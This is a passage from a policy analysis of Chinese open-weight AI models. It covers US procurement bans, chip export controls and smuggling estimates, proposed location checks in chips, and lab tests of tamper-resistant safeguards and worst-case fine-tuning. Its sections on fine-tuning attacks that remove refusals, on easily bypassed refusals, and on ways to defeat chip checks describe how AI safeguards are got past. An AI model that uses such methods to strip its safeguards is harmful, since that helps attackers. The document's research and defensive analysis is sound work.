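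A week before the Apex listing, Alibaba said it expected growth in its AI revenue to slow briefly in 2027 and recover by 2028, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* (2026). It hoped its own increasingly sophisticated chips would offset the longer-term effects of the American restrictions. A publicly traded company has reason to be careful about such forecasts, but this one concerns revenue, and Alibaba could earn less from its cloud while publishing as many models as before.

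Moonshot's release record up to November doesn't yet show a slowdown. It published K3.1 Pro about 100 days after K3, and by Raschka's measure the new model was about a month closer to the closed frontier at release than K3 had been. The remote-access rule came later, so its effects would appear in 2027 releases.

A longer interval between releases would matter even if each new model launched just as close to the frontier, because an open model falls another day behind for each day without a successor. If Moonshot released a model every 100 days, and each started 64 days behind as K3.1 Pro did, its best open model would trail the frontier by an average of 114 days. With a release every 200 days, the average would be 164 days. Denial would then have given software companies and other defenders about 50 more days to prepare for what a typical open model can do, without changing Moonshot's willingness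 to publish.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) suggests that one reason Chinese start-ups release their models openly is that they don't have enough chips to serve users and train the next model at the same time. Moonshot, for example, ran short of computing power after it launched K3. American chip controls may therefore weaken or delay Chinese models while making developers more likely to release them openly.

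### Restrictions through government purchasing

Every restriction on Chinese models that Congress had enacted by September 2026 worked through the government's own purchasing, according to Sharma. This avoids most of the legal difficulties of banning publication, since a government can generally decide what its own employees and contractors use. The annual defence act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The governors of Texas, New York and Virginia had already barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in January and February 2025.

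An act passed in December 2023 bars the Pentagon from signing contracts with companies on its list of "Chinese military companies" from 30 June 2026, and from buying their products through other suppliers a year later. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to the list on 8 June 2026. Both rejected the description, and Alibaba took legal action. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reported fears that tougher sanctions might follow.

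Two weeks after the update, Beijing restricted exports to, or government purchases from, a total of 56 American entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes this as a likely response to the Pentagon's list. If so, a measure that mainly affected defence contracts was enough to provoke retaliation, which helps explain why the administration hesitated over more than 100 Entity List additions.

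Some bills would go further than the enacted laws. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would keep AI from China and other designated adversaries out of federal agencies generally, with exceptions for purposes such as research. It appears not to have passed. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, which Congress has not enacted, would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. Those penalties could apply to a private citizen who downloads DeepSeek's weights. Seven senators have also urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the programme that removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from American telephone networks.

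A purchasing ban is a weak penalty on developers. DeepSeek earned little or nothing from the Pentagon, and a department that runs free weights on its own computers pays DeepSeek nothing. DeepSeek also couldn't escape the ban by closing its models, because the rule depends on who made them. The law has more influence over American contractors, which may remove Chinese models from all their products to avoid maintaining a separate version for the government. This could reduce the models' use in the United States and keep them out of sensitive systems, but procurement rules don't prevent people from using the models for cyberattacks.

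A late ban can be expensive, as the Huawei programme shows. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural networks and later had to add $3 billion, and the work is still unfinished. Replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing a radio mast, though Sharma expects the cost to rise as companies build more tools and train more engineers around Chinese models.

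### Beijing's power over its own developers

Moonshot and DeepSeek have far more to fear from Beijing than from Washington. Their staff, offices and most of their computers are in China, where the government can withhold approvals, investigate executives or stop a share listing. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. Chinese authorities have also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad broke export-control laws.

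In June and early July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, says the talks covered both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may invest in start-ups. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether any would take effect.

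A group of Chinese legal experts outlined a possible system in May. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, but more advanced technology would need a security review. The government could forbid public release of the most sensitive frontier models or restrict them to domestic use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion, which suggests official interest but does not make the proposal government policy.

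On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. Some observers took this as a promise to keep allowing open releases. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable and ended the speech with a warning about loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates to a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed. Xi's speech therefore left officials free to support open models in general and still forbid a particular release.

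Webster argues that the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, so its officials must not have seen the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, since the strongest models need expensive hardware and anyone trying to reach a large audience in China faces identity checks and surveillance. He thinks cyberattacks are a more likely reason for a clampdown. But in July a joint British and American assessment found that K3's offensive abilities were well behind those of the leading closed models.

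Inaction is imperfect evidence of a government's views, because ministries may disagree or a model may come out before anyone has finished assessing it. The talks in June and July show that some officials were already considering limits. Still, the government had time to consider the risks before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and two of Reuters's sources said in July that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos models finding weaknesses in Chinese software. Beijing nevertheless did not prevent the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

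Beijing may have tolerated the release because it values the influence that open models bring, or because it expects Chinese defenders to benefit from them too. Webster adds that cheap open models challenge American labs' business at a time when Washington is restricting China's access to chips. That gives Beijing a reason to resist if Washington demands a halt. Beijing could change its policy more easily if someone used a Chinese open-weight model to attack Chinese companies, because it would be protecting its own interests without appearing to give in to American pressure.

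## Measurements of chip and computing export controls

Export controls on chips are the main American attempt at deterrence by denial. Even if a Chinese lab doesn't fear American courts and has Beijing's permission to publish, it can't release a leading model if it lacks the chips to train one.

Governments can stop chips at a border far more easily than files. Supplying another customer means making and shipping another chip. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. Training also takes a lot of chips. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about two months to train DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually few. Smuggling ten chips into China therefore achieves far less than posting one copy of a model's weights, which everyone can then download.

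The controls still depend on threatened penalties. No physical barrier keeps a company in Malaysia from sending a server to Shenzhen, so American authorities threaten to penalize the manufacturers, dealers and cloud companies that handle the chips. Many of these companies have money, staff or suppliers within the authorities' reach.

### The rules since 2022

The first controls on advanced AI chips date from 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Commerce Department has changed them several times since, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed just within the existing limits. The purchase figures below are estimates from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

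| Date | American rule | What Chinese buyers could get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips that are fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips | A800 and H800, with slower links: about 237,000 in a year |
| October 2023 | Stricter limit on arithmetic speed | H20, much weaker for training: about 1.5 million by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20, relaxed in July | Little, because Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself |
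| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips up to the H200 | Possibly up to a million H200s |
| May 2026 | Licences enforced for foreign units of Chinese companies | Rented chips abroad |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips in data centres that rent heavily to Chinese companies | Smaller rentals, and whatever Commerce licenses |

The rules have not tightened steadily. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule could give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year, though it is unclear how many H200s Nvidia has delivered. The May 2026 guidance closed a gap that Commerce had created a year earlier when it stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* cites one industry source who estimated that hundreds of thousands of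 chips were exported through that gap.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, BIS began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

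The new rule took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public comments on it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that the chip will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

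"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3. That model is two years old and its successors probably needed much more computing, but a lab could still train smaller models below the limit. It can't avoid the limit by splitting one job across connected sites, because the rule counts data centres that share work as one.

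The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which Commerce considers more likely than most to be used for diversion. American companies and their subsidiaries don't need this licence, though suppliers must report the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions another exemption, for the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Enforcers may find it hard to tell whether a company uses rented chips only for recommendations or also to train language models.

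Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The Commerce Department has also threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, so this denial measure relies partly on threats against states.

Suppliers reacted well before the deadline. Within a week, sellers were offering thousands of Nvidia B300 chips meant for data centres with Chinese tenants, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Asian data centres looked for American customers instead, and rental prices dipped. Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). The chip consultancy SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business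 that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to a summary in *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

This is some of the clearest evidence that a threatened penalty can change behaviour quickly. It is too early to tell how much less Chinese labs will train as a result. Traders in Shenzhen, whom the rule barely affects, were still offering B300 servers a week after it took effect.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

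Estimates of smuggling usually count "H100-equivalents", a chip's peak speed divided by an H100's. This measure understates the usefulness of chips like the H20, which does arithmetic slowly but runs trained models well because its memory is fast.

CNAS (2025) made the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling, partly from online adverts. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. After accounting for other evidence and the unreliability of the adverts, CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range from about 20,000 to 800,000.

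Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The supply-side method starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, which would imply 1.2 million. After it also allows for false allegations and chips that never reached China, its median supply-side estimate is about 530,000. The demand-side method multiplies the estimated number of Chinese dealers by sales per dealer, then adds chips that bypass dealers, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

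ChinaTalk's median for the same two years is 452,000. The similarity is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. A single case can also change the results a lot. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of one prosecution.

Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest prosecution, which is plausible for one route if the total is in the hundreds of thousands. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, could document only $13.4 million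 of diverted shipments. However, it counted only chips named in the paperwork, and few smugglers are likely to name them.

The newest figure, from SemiAnalysis, is higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so that would be enough power for about a million H100s, or for fewer but more powerful recent chips.

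### Prosecutions and Huang's testimony

The prosecution that changed ChinaTalk's estimate is the largest so far. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which allegedly sent most of them on to China. The indictment traces $510 million of these servers to China in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set out non-working replicas for inspectors to count. Other cases are much smaller. A company called Hao Global probably got 1,776 H100s into China, according to a plea deal that Epoch AI cites.

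TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* describes a case in which one suspect warned another not to mention China in their messages. The threat of prosecution seems to have made them more careful but not to have stopped them, much as warning banners shortened computer intrusions without preventing them.

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its best chips into China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls and could not govern what happened further down the supply chain.

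Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Huang said he learned in 2024 of a government investigation into the company, and that Nvidia later found Megaspeed unwilling to let it examine some of the chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The testimony is strong evidence that smuggling happens, because Huang had a strong reason to deny it, but he did not estimate its scale.

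The profits help explain why people take the risk. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A dealer who buys $10 million worth and resells them at 1.5 times the price makes $5 million before expenses. If the chance of punishment is one in four, the penalty would have to be worth more than $20 million to deter a risk-neutral dealer. The real chance is probably lower, since journalists uncovered some of the known smuggling and many of the people involved are in China, where selling these chips is legal.

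The high prices also show that the controls have some effect. A lab that pays double gets half as many chips for its money, and Nvidia may not repair them. The black-market price of a rack of B300s reached $2.8 million in November 2026, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk added up every source of computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips they rented abroad. A second estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese models would need, gave nearly the same total.

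| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which China had roughly a seventh. American companies could presumably use most of the rest. The gap in new supply may be even larger. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 70% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total.

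Rented chips were the largest source, at more than a third of the total, which suggests that Commerce chose an important target in November. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs could use these chips for large training runs because of delays on long-distance connections, but those delays matter little if a training run's chips are all in one building in Malaysia, since engineers in Beijing only have to send instructions and receive results. Chinese limits on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

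Chinese developers have often said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips worried him more than money did. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower world knowledge partly to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. These statements and the delay reported at Z.ai suggest that the shortage is real, but they can't show how much stronger Chinese models would be without it.

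### Objections and replies

Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek's efficiency, arguing that if a lab can train a strong model on 2,048 chips, a shortage may only lead it to use chips more efficiently. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023, so the model doesn't show what a lab can do under the stricter rules. Labs with more chips can also adopt the same efficient methods. Supporters of the controls have more trouble explaining why the best Chinese open models have stayed only a few months behind the frontier with a fraction of the computing power. Distillation may explain part of this, and the lag might have been shorter without the controls, but progress clearly depends on more than chips.

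Chinese companies can also make their own chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei accounts for most of the domestic total. Huang has said that China is "right behind us", though Nvidia would gain from looser controls. Blablová and Rahman present more mixed evidence in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*: Chinese chips are closing the gap on several measures, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. Chinese manufacturers also struggle to get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

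Other critics worry that export controls deprive Nvidia of sales that could pay for research, and that China will have less to fear from a future threat to cut off American chips if it no longer buys them. Miller's findings on nuclear programmes support the second concern, because the states that gave way were the dependent ones. But China may become self-sufficient whatever Washington sells. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the decision to allow H200 sales did not appear to have changed China's drive to replace American technology. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 in 2025 also support this view. Selling chips might therefore preserve little leverage while helping Chinese labs train their next models.

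### Models that are already public

Chip controls can delay a model that a lab has yet to train, but they do little to stop people from running weights they have already downloaded, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of files would fit in the roughly 2.3 terabytes of fast memory on a single server with eight B300s. Even a Chinese company could rent such a server abroad and stay well below the new rule's limit, and a criminal in the United States wouldn't need a licence to use one.

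The number of chips someone has still limits how widely they can use a model. One server might support a small group of hackers, but running thousands of copies at once takes a large data centre. Many models also give better answers when they have more computing power to reason or to try a problem repeatedly. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways to monitor or restrict models in use and judged none adequate against a highly capable state. Many of these methods depend on a cloud company's cooperation, which someone running open weights on their own hardware doesn't need.

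### Location checks and other controls in the chip

An exporter usually knows where a chip went first but not where it is a year later. A location check would let the exporter or the government query the chip for its location.

In the most discussed design, each chip contains a secret key that its owner can't read. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns, proving that this particular chip replied. The server also times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres. A chip in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, could easily reply to a server in Singapore in that time. A chip in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. An owner could delay the reply to make a chip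 seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer.

The check is less precise near borders, since a chip in northern Vietnam and one in southern China may take almost the same time to respond. Slow networks could also make an honest customer's chips look suspiciously distant. A smuggler might extract a chip's key and use it to respond from a computer in Malaysia, or keep the chip offline. If chips stopped responding, the exporter would at least know which ones to look for, whereas replica servers might fool a human inspector for years. But a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese lab rents would pass the check, so location checks can't replace the remote-access rule.

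Much of the technology for tracking chips exists. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it, which Nvidia has not confirmed (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

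The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and lets it choose among location signals, inspections and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a company might have time to move incriminating equipment before an inspector arrives. By 8 December the House's annual defence bill included the Act, along with two other bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Congress was reportedly on track to pass them within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

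Researchers have proposed stronger mechanisms that no American law yet requires. A chip could slow down or stop unless it received a new digital licence every few months, so a smuggler couldn't avoid the control by keeping it offline. Designers could also let each chip exchange data at full speed with only a small, fixed group of others. That would be enough to run a model but would make training one harder. But labs might find ways to train with slower links, as DeepSeek did with the H800.

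A shutdown mechanism also means that a software fault or stolen signing key could disable thousands of legitimate chips. Foreign customers may not want hardware that the US government can turn off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions, but a law requiring them would give buyers a reason to choose Huawei.

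## Laboratory tests of safeguards built into open weights

Chip controls do little about a model that people have already downloaded, and threatened penalties do little about users nobody can identify. These limits would matter less if developers could publish models that stay safe no matter who uses them. Users can discard any filter outside the model, so the protection has to be in the weights.

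Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't remove its dangerous knowledge, which fine-tuning can bring out. Researchers have tried two stronger methods. One is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. The other is to train the model so that later fine-tuning has less effect on its safeguards. Each step of fine-tuning makes a small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples, and researchers often report how many steps a safeguard withstood.

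### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could prevent them from learning about biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers flagged about 8% of the documents because they contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. The stricter dataset excluded every flagged document. In the milder one, a small classifier restored some harmless documents for the last stage of training.

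The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about related but harmless biology, such as laboratory techniques in virology. On the version of the test that was hardest to answer by guessing, the models scored about as well as chance, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably drop. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the filtered-out subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, and did so for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added only after the main training.

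However, this attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 per chip per hour. A well-funded group could spend thousands of times as much, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test how well filtering would resist an attack on that scale.

Filtering also failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, so a user could supply some of the missing knowledge by connecting the models to a search engine. A second technique, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, did stop models from using the abstracts. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

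It is unclear how much this matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the dangerous text can read it without a model. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web for technical answers better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. A model that lacks the dangerous knowledge could then be much less useful to a criminal than one that has it, even with a search engine, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

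Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction. The 7,000 figure must be an extrapolation, because the largest training run used only about 100 times the computing power of the smallest. Still, the effect grew steadily with model size, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in biology, the neighbouring subject, and none in more distant ones.

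Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. An attacker needed about 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge after word-level filtering as after a leading unlearning method. After document filtering, the attacker needed only about 1.5 times as much text as after unlearning.

A milder version of filtering had no clear effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets and reused an older filter for weapons-related material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. The two models did about equally well in biology, possibly because half of a large dataset is enough to learn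 the subject.

Filtering probably works better against some dangers than others. In biology, much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, and Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that a model learns these from particular documents and can't easily work them out. But the company, an American developer of open-weight models, calls this an open research question, because a capable enough model might deduce what the filter removed. Hacking is harder to filter because a model that can find a software flaw in order to fix it can usually also find one to exploit, and both skills draw on ordinary programming. The best evidence for filtering therefore concerns biology rather than computer intrusion, which is the best-measured danger from current open models.

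The tested models were also small. Meta's Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses.

### Training that resists fine-tuning

In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to stay safe after them. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other teams later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues found that, across the field, developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred steps in other researchers' tests.

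Part of the problem is that inventors choose which attacks to test. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix this by subjecting 21 open models to the same nine kinds of tampering, with a search over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It scored the models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. Tampering could push every model above 0.74, including five with added defences, one of which was TAR. These tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, so they don't contradict the results on filtering.

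PATCHER, a newer method described in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), does better. It simulates a long attack, records how the attack changed the weights, and trains the model to behave safely even with that change added. Earlier methods had to simulate a new attack for every adjustment to the model, so including long attacks took too much computation. PATCHER can include them because it uses each simulated attack many times.

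In the main experiments, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, attacks on PATCHER succeeded 16–71% of the time, depending on the attack data and the test. Attacks on TAR succeeded 72–97% of the time, more often than attacks on a model with only ordinary safety training (25–76%). PATCHER's headline result, a 53–68% cut in attackers' success compared with the next-best method, comes from one of three sets of attack data. In the least favourable comparison, success fell only from 76% to 71%. This weakest result is the most informative about a determined attacker, who can try several approaches and use the one that works best.

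Even a much better defence might not delay an attacker long or cost them much. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training text may be harder, but researchers don't know how much of an obstacle that is.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't make its model's safeguards permanent can still test what the model could do without them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to a "High" level of ability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. For biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

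Wallace and colleagues answered these questions by attacking gpt-oss themselves. They assumed an opponent with expert skills and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first fine-tuned the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained some versions to be as good as possible at biology, with web access, and others at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

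The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below "High", on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It was slightly ahead of the best open models of the time. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and extra training had barely improved it. No version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" and would add little to the existing risk, and it published the weights.

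Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because they didn't fine-tune the Chinese ones in the same way. But a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and didn't try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out.

A more basic difficulty is that each release raises the baseline for judging the next. If five developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the best one available, each can truthfully say that it added little, even though the fifth may be far more dangerous than the first. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged its model against its own moving standard without outside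 oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

Thinking Machines later did a similar study of its two Inkling models. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to existing open models in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. The company says the decision to release was easier because its models are not at the frontier, and it expects the balance to change as they get closer.

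### What government testers found

Governments can test a model whether or not its developer has done so. The fullest public example is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. The most capable closed models ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

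The other test used a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations that an attacker has already entered.

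Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Other recent open models were similarly compliant. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but these refusals were easy to bypass. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it.

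The testers turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so a criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a closed model that is better at hacking. The attacks are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

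Government testing gives defenders some warning, but the assessment of Kimi K3 could not delay the release. It was also less demanding than OpenAI's worst-case study, because the testers ran a limited set of tests and did not report fine-tuning the model for hacking. Such results go out of date quickly, since Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro about 100 days later.

### Costs and adoption

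| Method | Cost in money or computing | Cost in performance | Open-weight developers known to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Under 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance* | Little measured outside the filtered subject | OpenAI, and several others that report some safety-related selection of data |
| Training that resists fine-tuning | Repeated simulated attacks during training | Loss of fluency and knowledge in earlier methods, less in PATCHER | None known among the most popular models |
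| Worst-case fine-tuning before release | $1 million or more, to match the attacker OpenAI assumed | None, since it doesn't change the released model | OpenAI and Thinking Machines |

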